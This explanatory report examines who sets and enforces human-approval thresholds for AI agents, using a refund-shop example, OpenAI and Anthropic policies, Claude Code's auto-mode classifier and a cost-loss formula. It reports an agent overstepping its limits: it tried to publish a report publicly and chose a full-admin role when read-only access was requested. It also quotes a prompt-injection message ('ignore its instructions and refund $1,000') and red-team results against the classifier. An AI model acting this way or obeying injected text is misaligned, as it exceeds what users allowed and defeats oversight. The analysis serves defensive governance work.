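# Who Sets the Thresholds for Human Approval of AI Decisions, and Who Enforces Them

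## What an approval threshold is and who can set one

An approval threshold is the rule that determines which of an AI agent's actions need a person's consent. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file. The approval gate is the mechanism that holds an action until a person, called the approver, accepts or rejects it. Without a threshold, the gate would stop either every action or none, so someone has to set one. The company that builds the gate often isn't the one that bears the consequences of mistakes.

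An imaginary online shop uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy, and pays or declines the refund. In this example, the shop is the "customer", meaning the business that uses the system (EU law calls it the "deployer"). The "platform" is the company that supplies the model, the agent product or the development kit. People requesting refunds are called "shoppers" to distinguish them from the customer.

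At two minutes each, reviewing every request would take about 333 hours a month, roughly the working time of two full-time employees. Without any review, every mistaken payment would leave the shop's account within seconds. The managers want something in between, such as a rule that a person reviews every refund above $200.

### One refund, from proposal to payment

A shopper writes that a $340 coat arrived with a torn lining. The agent finds the order, matches it to the policy and calls the payment system to refund $340. That call is the proposal, and no money has moved yet.

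*Set up two-party approvals*, a help page from the payments company Stripe, describes how a shop can require approval for such a refund. An administrator at the shop writes a rule that specifies an action, conditions such as an amount, and the reviewers. The shop also gives its agent an "agent-tagged" key, a credential that marks the agent's calls as coming from an agent. When the call for $340 meets the rule's conditions, Stripe returns an error to the agent and opens an approval request. A reviewer approves or denies the request in a web dashboard or phone app, and nobody can approve their own request. Stripe completes the refund automatically if the reviewer approves it and discards the request otherwise.

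A request that nobody approves within 14 days expires. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, treats such a timeout as a third outcome alongside approval and rejection, and lets the organisation choose whether it ends the action or leaves it on hold. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a safe fallback, typically blocking the operation. Blocking is safe for the shop, but the shopper with the torn coat waits two weeks and is then refused without anyone having decided the case.

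The approver also needs enough information to judge the request. An approver who sees only "refund $340, yes or no?" has little reason to say no. AWS asks for the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences to be shown alongside the proposed action. For the coat, that would mean showing the shopper's photograph, the purchase date and the relevant clause of the returns policy.

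### Kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is based on the type of action. For example, a company might require human approval for every refund but not for messages about delivery times. Such a rule is easy to write, but it requires the same approval for a $6 refund as for a $6,000 one.

A dollar threshold fixes that. If 400 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests exceed $200, an approver who reviews only those sees about 20 each working day, which one person can manage.

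A different test is reversibility, meaning whether the shop can undo the action and how quickly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, ranks it first among five properties that limit how far to automate an action, because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". Refunds are hard to classify this way because the shop can correct a wrongly declined refund by paying it later, but to correct a wrongly paid one it has to get money back from a shopper who may never answer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists making payments as an example of an irreversible action.

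Some thresholds use the model's stated confidence. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract* describes one for document-reading software, where human review starts when a field's confidence score falls within a range the customer specifies. (AWS closed that review service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*.) The shop could similarly send a person every refund where the agent's confidence is below, say, 90%. This only works if the score is low when the agent is wrong. If the agent misreads the purchase date but reports 98% confidence, the refund goes through without human review.

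The last kind of threshold is a cumulative total. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, points out in an article on delegating work to agents that many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss. Under the $200 rule, the agent could in principle pay $199 on each of the month's 10,000 requests, or $1.99 million, without any approval. A running cap would limit that, for example by requiring approval once the day's refunds pass $5,000. Stripe offers a similar condition based on the number of requests within a period, which would catch a burst of small refunds but does not track their total value.

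Shops can combine these. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical textbook, gives one rule that joins three of them:

escalate if and only if *p* < τ, or the action is in *A*, or cost > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action succeeds, τ is the confidence threshold, *A* is the set of irreversible actions and *B* is the amount the agent may spend alone. Because "or" joins the conditions, each one can only add requests to the approver's queue. Suppose the shop sets *B* at $200 and then, following the Singapore list, puts refunds in *A*. All 10,000 requests now go to a person whatever their amount, so how the shop classifies a refund can matter more than the limit it sets.

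Two further triggers depend more on how the agent behaves than on the action itself. IMDA suggests a checkpoint for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside the scope of its work. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests one for repeated failure, such as when an agent still can't understand what a shopper wants after several attempts.

### What a wrong refund decision can cost

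Financial harm is money the shop loses through the action itself. ITWeb describes an agent that pays a refund and closes the file. The finance department later finds that the purchase fell outside the refund window and the customer never returned the item, so the shop has lost both the money and the goods.

Legal harm is liability to a court, a regulator or a contract partner. For example, the agent might refuse to refund a faulty kettle when consumer law entitles the shopper to the money. Reputational harm is the loss of trust and future sales. A shopper might post about the agent's refusal to refund a funeral wreath that arrived a day late, leading other shoppers to go elsewhere.

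The $200 rule misses the refusals in the kettle and wreath cases because Stripe applies it only when somebody creates a refund. A shop that wants a person to review refusals needs a second rule inside the agent's own software, for example one that treats "decline refund" as an action needing approval. The price of an item is also a poor guide to the harm, since refusing a refund on a $30 kettle can lead to a legal claim. A shop can estimate all three harms in money and calculate a threshold from them, provided it counts wrong refusals as well as wrong payments.

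### Before, during and after the act

Approval happens before the act. It is easy to confuse with monitoring, in which a person watches the agent at work and can interrupt it, and with review afterwards, in which a person reads the records and tries to repair what went wrong. IMDA's scale of human involvement runs from a person approving every action to an agent that needs no approval but may face an audit later. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, likewise separates the approver from the observer among the five roles it gives to users. (Operator, collaborator and consultant are the others.)

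In the shop, an approver can stop a bad refund before it is paid. A supervisor watching a live dashboard may notice six refunds to the same address and pause the agent, but only after the money has gone. An auditor finds the refunds the following week, and the shop starts writing to the shopper to get the money back. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A payment that takes two seconds can go through before the supervisor presses the button.

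*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When the available time is shorter, a person cannot approve each action beforehand. Most shoppers can wait a day for a refund, so there is time for a person to approve it before it is paid.

A business can use several of these forms at once. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests. An AI agent resolves about 60% of them, such as password resets, with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% go through an approval gate, where the agent proposes a fix and waits for an engineer to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

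### Who could set the threshold

Five parties could decide that the shop's figure is $200, and they hold different information.

| Party | Information about the shop | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | How its models fail across many customers; which tool calls move money | The shop's margins, returns policy and fraud losses |
| Customer (the shop) | Prices, margins, past disputes, staff time | How the model behaves in cases the shop has not met |
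| Individual user (a support employee) | Particular shoppers and today's queue | The shop's total exposure |
| Regulator | The law, and complaints from across the sector | One shop's figures, unless it asks for them |
| The model itself | The text of the request and any records the shop connects | Everything outside that text |

Some companies do not fit a single row. IMDA divides the platform's side of the chain into model developers, platform providers, tool providers and builders of finished systems, and notes that one organisation can hold several roles. Stripe processes the shop's payments, so it has a record of past refunds that a company supplying only the model would lack.

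The table favours having the customer set the threshold, at least for a figure like $200. *When Not to Automate* (2026), which proposes a procedure for deciding which work to leave with people, takes a similar position. Its thresholds vary by domain, jurisdiction and appetite for risk, and the institution "must own and document" them. A regulator can still narrow the choice by requiring human involvement in certain decisions.

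Individual employees can change a threshold without anyone calling it a change. AWS describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a pattern once and later actions that match it run without further approval. An employee tired of approving $210 refunds one by one could use a standing approval to raise the shop's limit in an afternoon. AWS advises tying each standing approval to a specific command or resource, keeping it revocable, and never issuing one that covers a whole type of action.

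The model can also set part of the rule. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which developers label each action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling a page never does. For the "maybe" cases, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user.

This arrangement has a weakness in a shop, because the shopper writes some of the text that the model reads. OpenAI's guide to building agents gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to make the final decision on how risky an action is, with a language model's classification as an optional extra. A fixed rule is also enough to check whether an amount, such as $340, is over a $200 limit.

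### Supplying, defaulting, requiring, enforcing

Four steps separate a product that can pause a refund from a shop in which a person reliably sees it.

Supplying a gate means making the pause possible. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page for developers who build with its agent kit, describes a gate in which the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the run stops and returns a list of pending actions. The developer's application approves or rejects them, and the run resumes.

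A default is what the system does if the customer changes no settings. Stripe maintains default approval rules for agent-tagged keys. These rules cover refunds and other actions, and the shop can edit or delete them.

A requirement is a sentence in a contract or a policy, such as "a manager approves every refund above $200". Enforcement is a technical block, a check or a penalty that makes the customer use the approval step.

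The refund agent can have the first three and still pay out $340 without human review. Suppose the payment system offers approval rules, the default rule covers refunds, and both the platform's contract and the shop's own handbook require human review of large ones. In November the sales begin, the queue reaches 600, and an administrator deletes the rule. Refunds go out in seconds again, even though the contract and the handbook still require review. Stripe logs the deletion in the account's security history, but refunds keep going out unreviewed until somebody reads the entry and acts on it.

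A developer could also get around the rule without deleting it, by connecting the agent with an ordinary key, which Stripe's defaults for agents do not cover. Or the developer could copy OpenAI's sample code, in which a short loop prints the name of each pending action and then approves it. The loop is meant to demonstrate the mechanism, and OpenAI writes that "a person or policy" should decide. But a business that left the loop unchanged would approve every action automatically.

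While Stripe's rule is active, the agent receives an error and cannot pay. IMDA recommends system-level controls like this over written instructions to the agent, and ITWeb warns that a spending limit offers little protection if the payment system lets the agent exceed it. But nothing in the rule obliges the shop to keep it. That would take a platform that refuses to process agent refunds without a rule, or an auditor or regulator who checks and can impose a penalty. Stripe does have a setting, which the shop must turn on itself, that requires a second person's approval before anyone changes or deletes an approval rule. This would have stopped the administrator in November from acting alone.

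## What platform documents provide, require and leave to the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic supply the models behind many business agents, and each publishes two kinds of document about human approval. Developer documentation explains how to make an agent pause and what happens by default. Usage policies list the purposes for which customers must have a person review the result. Neither company sets a dollar amount above which a person must approve an action, so a shop that wants a person to approve refunds over $200 has to choose that threshold and build the rule itself.

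### Setting the pause in OpenAI's kit

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, its development kit for agents, a developer turns on approval one tool at a time with a setting called `needsApproval`. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the kit, gives two ways to fill it in. The value "true" stops every call to the tool. A function, meaning a few lines of the developer's own code, stops only the calls that meet a condition. OpenAI's sample functions hold an email whose subject contains the word "spam" and a weather lookup for San Francisco. The shop's version could be a single line:

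`needsApproval: async (_context, { amount }) => amount > 200`

The shop sets the threshold of 200 and chooses what to measure. In OpenAI's sample tool for cancelling an order, the agent passes along only an order number, so the code would have to look up the order's cost before applying a rule based on value. OpenAI provides the approval setting but leaves it off by default, so a refund tool written without `needsApproval` issues refunds without pausing for approval.

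Where the developer has asked for approval, the shop's application can save the state of the paused run, shut down for the night and resume the same run in the morning. The pause also works when the refund tool belongs to a second agent that the first one called, because the approval request still appears in the main run.

OpenAI's automatic checks, which it calls guardrails, have more gaps. According to OpenAI, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Neither would run for a refund agent in the middle. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect, which for the shop is the payment call.

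### Who answers the request

The documented procedure doesn't check whether a person answered the request, so the short sample described earlier, whose loop approves every pending action, is a valid use of the kit. The longer sample in OpenAI's other guide does ask someone, by printing a question in the terminal and waiting for a "y" or an "n". Both samples use the same gate and differ only in the code that answers it. OpenAI guarantees only that the gate will pause the action, so a customer who wants a person to decide has to arrange that.

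Even the sample that includes a human approver gives that person little information. It shows the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, so an approver handling the torn coat would see an order number, perhaps the figure 340, and a request to approve or reject. The shopper's photograph and the returns policy would appear only if the shop built a screen for them. The kit does let the approver send the model a message with a rejection, such as "ask for a photo first", which is more useful than a rejection alone.

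Several options reduce how often someone has to answer an approval request. With `alwaysApprove`, one approval covers the same tool for the rest of the run, even if the application saves the run and resumes it later. This matters little if the shop starts a new run for each complaint, but if it handles the overnight queue in a single run, approving a $210 refund this way also approves the $3,400 refund that follows.

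For some tools, including those that run shell commands or apply changes to files, the developer can supply code that answers approval requests immediately, so the run never pauses. Ordinary function tools, probably including a refund tool, don't have that option. An agent that operates a computer screen can bundle several actions into one call, so one approval may cover both moving the pointer and clicking.

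OpenAI has an automated reviewer for Codex, its own coding agent. Applications that customers build with the Agents SDK do not get it automatically. OpenAI tells their developers to "add review and enforcement to your own harness" (the software that surrounds the model).

The same page gives specific rules for authorised cybersecurity work. OpenAI tells developers to compare each proposed action with a written scope that covers the target, the identity making the call and the permitted time window. They should refuse certain actions, such as stealing credentials, and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person to review. If the review times out, the action should not run. These rules are close to a complete threshold. OpenAI can write them because credential theft is out of bounds in nearly any engagement and the customer has already written down the rest in the scope document.

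### Advice on high-risk actions

OpenAI's advice for business agents in general is looser. In its guide to building agents, OpenAI suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool only reads data or also changes it, whether the change can be undone, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automatic check or send the action to a person.

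OpenAI's guide lists "authorizing large refunds" as an action that calls for human oversight, alongside cancelling orders and making payments. It doesn't define "large", which is reasonable because $340 is a large refund for a sock shop and a small one for a sofa shop, but it also gives no method for working out the figure. The guide lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents well, too, so a shop following it would let an agent approve refunds, keep the large ones for a person, and have to set the threshold itself.

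OpenAI recommends human oversight only until confidence in the agent's reliability grows, and doesn't say how much evidence is enough. A shop might relax its reviews after 100 refunds without a mistake. But an agent that gets one refund in 200 wrong has about a 61% chance of making no mistakes in the first 100. At 10,000 requests a month, it would make about 50 wrong decisions.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) give a general reason for leaving so much to the customer. OpenAI wants people to use its tools safely "while maximizing your control over how you use them".

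### Where the usage policies require a person

The usage policies take some choices away from the customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy printed in November 2025, banned automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The current version, in force since 20 November 2026, replaces "decisions" with "actions" and defines the term. According to OpenAI's changelog, an update of 21 October 2026 clarified the requirements for high-stakes uses.

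The definition covers any step, including a transaction or a submission, that has a material effect on someone's rights, safety, access to essential services, or a similarly important interest. OpenAI lists twelve areas as examples, including housing, employment, insurance and financial activities. The change matters for agents because the definition now explicitly includes submissions. Under the old wording, a customer could have argued that an agent filing a form with a benefits office makes no decision, because the office does.

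Anthropic's requirement has changed more. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. A firm selling CV-ranking software to employers could have read this as an exemption, since only the employer's staff saw the rankings.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* no longer contains that limit. It applies the requirements to anyone who uses the company's products to make high-risk recommendations, which include screening and ranking job candidates. The law firm Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) dates the announcement to 8 October and the start of the new rules to 12 November 2026. In a statement that appears in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, Anthropic presents the change as a clarification of the requirements in areas like health and finance, but for the CV-ranking firm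 it looks more like a new obligation.

The two policies differ most in how closely they describe the review.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What needs review | High-stakes actions that materially affect a person, in areas "such as" the twelve listed | Recommendations about an individual in eleven defined areas |
| Who reviews | A human | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one |
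| When | Not specified | Before the advice reaches the individual or anyone carries out the decision |
| Reviewer's powers | Not specified | Authority to change the recommendation |
| Telling the person affected | Not part of this rule | Required |
| Exemption for good news | None listed | Four kinds of wholly favourable decision |

Under OpenAI's wording, a customer could claim to comply by having a junior employee look through a sample of decisions the next day. Anthropic rules that out by requiring a qualified person to review the recommendation "meaningfully" and beforehand, but it doesn't define "meaningfully" or set a minimum time per case. A reviewer with the right credentials and authority could still clear 300 insurance refusals in an hour, spending 12 seconds on each.

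Neither policy clearly covers an ordinary refund. Retail refunds are not among Anthropic's eleven areas, and OpenAI's definition depends on whether $340 materially affects the shopper. The kettle case from the previous section comes closer to being covered. Anthropic's rules probably don't apply if the agent only applies the shop's returns policy, but telling the shopper that consumer law gives her no right to a refund may count as advising an individual on her legal rights, which is the first area on the list. The requirement could therefore apply to one of the agent's messages and not to the next.

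Anthropic also exempts cases where the model carries out a decision that a person has already made, or applies a fixed rule without exercising judgment about the individual. A lender that rejects every applicant below a certain income could let Claude apply that rule without a reviewer, but it needs a reviewer if Claude weighs the applicant's circumstances.

Anthropic's rule protects the person affected by a decision, since it exempts favourable decisions from human review. Where the law permits, an insurer may let an agent pay a claim in full without review, but not refuse it or pay only part of it. A $9,000 claim paid in full therefore needs no reviewer, while the same claim paid at $8,000 does. The full payment may be riskier for the insurer, which loses more if the claim is fraudulent. Stripe's approval rules, by contrast, cover refunds the shop pays but not those it refuses. An insurer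 or shop subject to Anthropic's rule has to add its own threshold if it also wants to protect its own money.

For equipment that can injure people, such as vehicles or industrial presses, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, rather than approve its actions. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on speed, force or temperature must be enforced by the equipment itself or by a controller that works independently of the model's output. The customer still chooses the limits, but a wrong command from the model can't push the machine past them. The rules for advice and decisions are weaker because they depend on the customer assigning a reviewer.

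### What the companies disclose about enforcement

OpenAI used to check applications before they went live, through a process its policy changelog calls "App Review". From October 2022, developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. In November, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

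OpenAI still requires prior approval to give third parties direct access to its models or to use them for national security or law enforcement. A business that automates loan decisions does not have to show OpenAI its review procedure first. If OpenAI later finds that nobody reviewed the decisions, it can withdraw access or impose other penalties, and the business can appeal.

Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, in which its Safeguards Team monitors use and the company may warn customers or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Neither policy requires customers to keep records of their reviews or send them in. The platform company can see little of the review itself, because it takes place in the customer's own software. For example, an insurer that sends its refusals to a qualified reviewer and one that sends them straight to claimants may make identical requests to the model.

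In the same update, Anthropic also bans sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. It can enforce this rule more directly because the abuse happens inside the conversation, which Claude can end. Hindustan Times reports that ending conversations will remain the primary means of enforcing the ban. Anthropic describes no equivalent block on a hiring decision that nobody reviewed. Marks & Clerk ask how Anthropic's safety teams will act on the updated terms, and whether contract terms are a sufficient remedy without government regulation.

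The policies are clearer about who is responsible. Anthropic holds the qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of what the customer delivers or decides, and users responsible for the actions their agents take through tools, browsers and connected systems. OpenAI says its rules do not replace legal requirements or professional duties, so a customer can meet every condition in the usage policy and still break the law.

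OpenAI applies a similar rule to ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for individual users. Users must not make automated decisions in sensitive domains, such as migration or law enforcement, without human involvement. This makes the individual user responsible for compliance, though that person may have no compliance department and may not have read the policy.

### How Claude Code stopped asking by default

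A usage policy works only if customers read it and act on it, whereas a default takes effect even if they do nothing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, is a recent example. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that the agent originally asked the user to approve each file write and shell command. Some developers found this so disruptive that they switched off the permission controls entirely.

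In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The feature began as an opt-in preview for Team plans, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained how administrators could disable it.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the company's individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had pinned a different default. On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default the next week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which extended the change beyond programming.

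In August auto mode remained opt-in on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's developer platform and cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to make it the default there too, and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. On older versions, Enterprise users start in Manual mode, where Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. An organisation's settings can change the starting mode.

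So at a company that had never configured the setting, approval of individual actions passed from a person to a model without anyone there deciding that it should. Nothing changed at companies where an administrator had pinned Manual mode.

### What the automated check blocks

The classifier is meant to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

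Anthropic gives two examples from its own staff. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The check stopped both actions. Each would have completed the task but went well beyond what the person had asked for.

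The customer determines what counts as "outside". Help Net Security reports that, by default, the classifier trusts the folder the user is working in and the remote copies of the code project linked to it. It treats everything else as external, including the company's own cloud storage, until an administrator lists it as trusted. The check blocks routine work if the list is incomplete and lets data go to places it shouldn't if the list is too broad.

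Sending code or secrets outside the organisation belongs to a stricter category, which the classifier is designed never to approve. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also suspends a user's own permission rules if they are so broad that they would allow almost any command.

Anthropic had outside firms attack the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the retest used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more credible. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to attacks built to defeat the classifier and does not estimate its miss rate in ordinary use.

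A second test, by Trajectory Labs, provides less evidence about the classifier. It used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. None of the 720 attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode succeeded, compared with 5.83% of attempts against an OpenAI model under Codex's automated reviewer. But even with all of Claude Code's permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models and auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the comparison.

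### What administrators can fix in place

An administrator can use `defaultMode` to set the starting mode for an organisation, or `disableAutoMode` to remove auto mode. Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic cites, used the same central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

Individual rules are easier to get wrong. Administrators can add a "soft deny" rule to the classifier, but a developer who adds an exception can override it. Anthropic describes this combination as "not a hard policy boundary". A rule under `permissions.deny` in the centrally managed settings is a hard boundary, because it blocks the action before the classifier sees it and nobody at a lower level can override it. An administrator who wanted to stop an agent from deleting customer records could easily add a soft deny rule instead and assume that the agent could never delete them.

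Administrators can use "ask" rules to require a human decision. Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves a tool with an explicit ask rule, in any mode. The same applies to tools whose makers have marked them as needing user interaction and, in sessions where the setting applies, to any connection to an outside service that the organisation has set to "ask". A payments company could therefore require a prompt for its refund tool even if neither Anthropic nor a shop using the tool had thought to do so.

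With these settings, the shop could mark the refund tool as "ask", but a person would then have to approve every refund again, including the $6 ones. To require approval only for refunds above $200, the shop would need something that checks the amount, such as Stripe's approval rule.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the limits of a general threshold

Anthropic defends the change partly on safety grounds. Users approved 97% of the old prompts, and in a test with 1,053 paid testers, most let a dangerous command through, while the classifier blocked most of the same commands. Anthropic argues that reviewing can become a habit, and that the old default gave developers dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day while they were busy with something else. Prompts that people approve without reading give little protection, and Anthropic may well be right that its classifier is safer.

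The other reason is output. Auto mode lets Claude work for hours without interruption, and Anthropic says that users in Team and Enterprise organisations that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Anthropic does not say it assigned people to auto mode at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of developer who turns it on. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people leaving agents running.

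At Adobe and Nuro, two of the customers Anthropic describes, engineers still review the finished pull request, but not each command. Reviewing at the end works for code because someone can reject it before it goes live, but it would not help with an action that takes effect during the session, such as making a payment or deleting a database.

The new default is still a threshold, and Anthropic sets it for everyone. This makes sense for harms that nearly all customers want to avoid. Hardly any business wants an agent to publish its source code or shut down two thousand running processes by mistake, and Anthropic sees far more of these failures than any one customer does.

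Suppose an employee asks Claude to clear the refund queue, which includes the $340 coat. The employee has asked for that refund, and the shop has told the classifier to trust the payment system. Nothing in Anthropic's published description indicates that the classifier would treat a $340 refund differently from a $34 one, unless the shop has written its refund limit where the check applies it.

The automated check also does not satisfy Anthropic's usage policy. Under the policy, a landlord who has Claude reject rental applications in auto mode still needs a qualified person, not just a classifier, to review each rejection. Anthropic's announcement does not describe any block that would stop a landlord from skipping this review. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on),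 but it leaves users to decide which changes are high-stakes.

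## Theory: how to calculate a threshold and who should set it

The shop still has to work out its own dollar limit. Every review costs money, but it saves money only when the agent is wrong and the approver notices, so the shop should review a refund if the expected saving is larger than the cost. This calculation is simple, but estimating its inputs accurately is harder. Deciding who should set the limit is also harder, because the business that sets it doesn't always pay for the mistakes.

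### Building the rule from one refund

Suppose a review costs the shop $4, the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and the approver never makes a mistake. The shop then pays for 50 reviews, or $200, on average to stop one wrong refund. Reviews therefore save money only on refunds above $200, which is also the limit the managers had in mind. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, calls this the standard cost-loss model, in which an answer should be reviewed when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents.

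An approver who catches only 80% of wrong refunds has to review 62.5 refunds on average to stop one, which raises the limit to $250. The approver will also refuse some correct refunds. If they refuse 2% of them, and each mistaken refusal costs the shop $10 in apologies and staff time, the average review costs about 20 cents more and the limit rises to about $262.

In general, review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

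| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the action is wrong | 2% |
| *d* | Detection rate, the share of wrong actions the approver rejects | 80% |
| *L* | Loss from a wrong action | The amount of the refund |
| *c* | Cost of one review | $4 |
| *f* | Share of good actions the approver wrongly refuses | 2% |
| *G* | Cost of each wrongful refusal | $10 |

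The threshold is the value of *L* at which the two sides are equal, here $4.196 ÷ 0.016, or about $262. For the $340 coat, a review saves an expected $5.44 and costs $4.20, so it's worth doing. For a $34 scarf, it would save an expected 54 cents, which is less than the review costs.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a very similar rule for software that reads invoices and other financial documents. It represents the approver's mistakes with one number, the chance that an error remains after review. It also notes that no level of doubt justifies a review when the possible loss is small enough. For example, spending $4 to check a $3 refund loses money even if the agent is certain to be wrong.

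All the losses have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, uses a well-known set of German loan data to show how easy this is to get wrong. The published costs to the bank are 1 for refusing a good borrower and 0 for refusing a bad one, although a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of cash in both cases. The $10 for *G* includes only the shop's own cost. A shopper who doesn't get the $340 she is owed loses far more, so counting her loss would make *G* larger.

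### How the inputs move the threshold

| Change from the values above | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $262 |
| A review costs $1 | $75 |
| The agent gets 5% of refunds wrong | $105 |
| The agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong | $1,050 |
| The approver catches 13.6% of wrong refunds | $1,543 |
| Each error also causes $200 of legal and reputational harm | $62 |
| The shop bears only half of the loss | $525 |

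The $4 cost of a review includes $1 for two minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour. The other $3 accounts for the interruption, the software and the shopper's wait. A shop that counted only wages would review refunds of $75 or more.

The detection rate matters even more. The 13.6% in the table comes from one experiment on approvers and is only an illustration. With an approver that weak, the shop should stop reviewing refunds between $262 and $1,543, but those refunds are no safer than before. An unreviewed $1,000 refund still carries an expected loss of $20. Reviews don't help much above the new threshold either. On a $2,000 refund, the expected loss is $40, and the review removes only $5.44 of it. So nobody can tell from a high threshold alone whether the agent is reliable or the approver misses most errors.

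*READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on AI agents, reached a similar result with test data. It held the agents' recorded performance fixed and varied the assumed success rate of the human reviewers. The reliability that the combined system could reach depended more on that assumed rate than on the agents' ability. A shop might therefore gain more from showing its approver the photograph of the torn lining than from adjusting the dollar limit.

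### Legal and reputational harm

If each wrong decision carries $200 of expected legal and reputational harm on top of the refund, review is worth its cost for any refund above $62. If the extra harm reached about $262, the shop should review every refund, including the $6 ones. The calculation can also start from the limit. A shop that keeps its limit at $200 with this approver is acting as if each error costs it $62 beyond the refund.

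The $200 figure is much harder to check than the other inputs. The finance department can count coats that never came back, but a lawsuit may happen only once in several years, and a shopper who goes elsewhere without complaining leaves no record. An expected loss of $200 could be a 1% chance of a $20,000 claim or a 0.01% chance of a $2 million one.

Even if the shop finds 1,000 past errors and none led to a claim, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the true chance of a claim as high as 0.3%. At that rate, claims of $20,000 would cost an average of $60 per error and lower the threshold to about $202. Claims of $2 million would cost an average of $6,000 per error, and the shop should review everything. The formula also gives the same threshold for a steady loss of $200 per error as for a 0.01% chance of losing $2 million. A small shop that the larger claim would bankrupt has good reason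 to set a lower threshold than the formula gives.

A legal duty to review changes the calculation because the shop breaks the rule every time it skips a review, including in the 98% of cases where the agent is right. In the formula, skipping a review costs money only when the agent is wrong. Once the expected penalty for a skipped review exceeds about $4.20, reviewing every case is cheaper whatever the amount at stake, and the shop might not be legally allowed to consider the cost at all. A contract that requires human review has the same effect if somebody enforces it. Neither kind of duty raises the detection rate, so an approver who catches 13.6% of errors could satisfy a rule that only requires a person to look.

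### Where the rule comes from

The idea is older than AI agents. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, where the machine does not name the character. The rule now known as Chow's rule dates from a 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example. If the penalty is 0.2 for a rejection and 1 for an error, the machine should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is above 80%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, explains that the rule works only if the penalty for a rejection is larger than for a correct answer and smaller than for an error.

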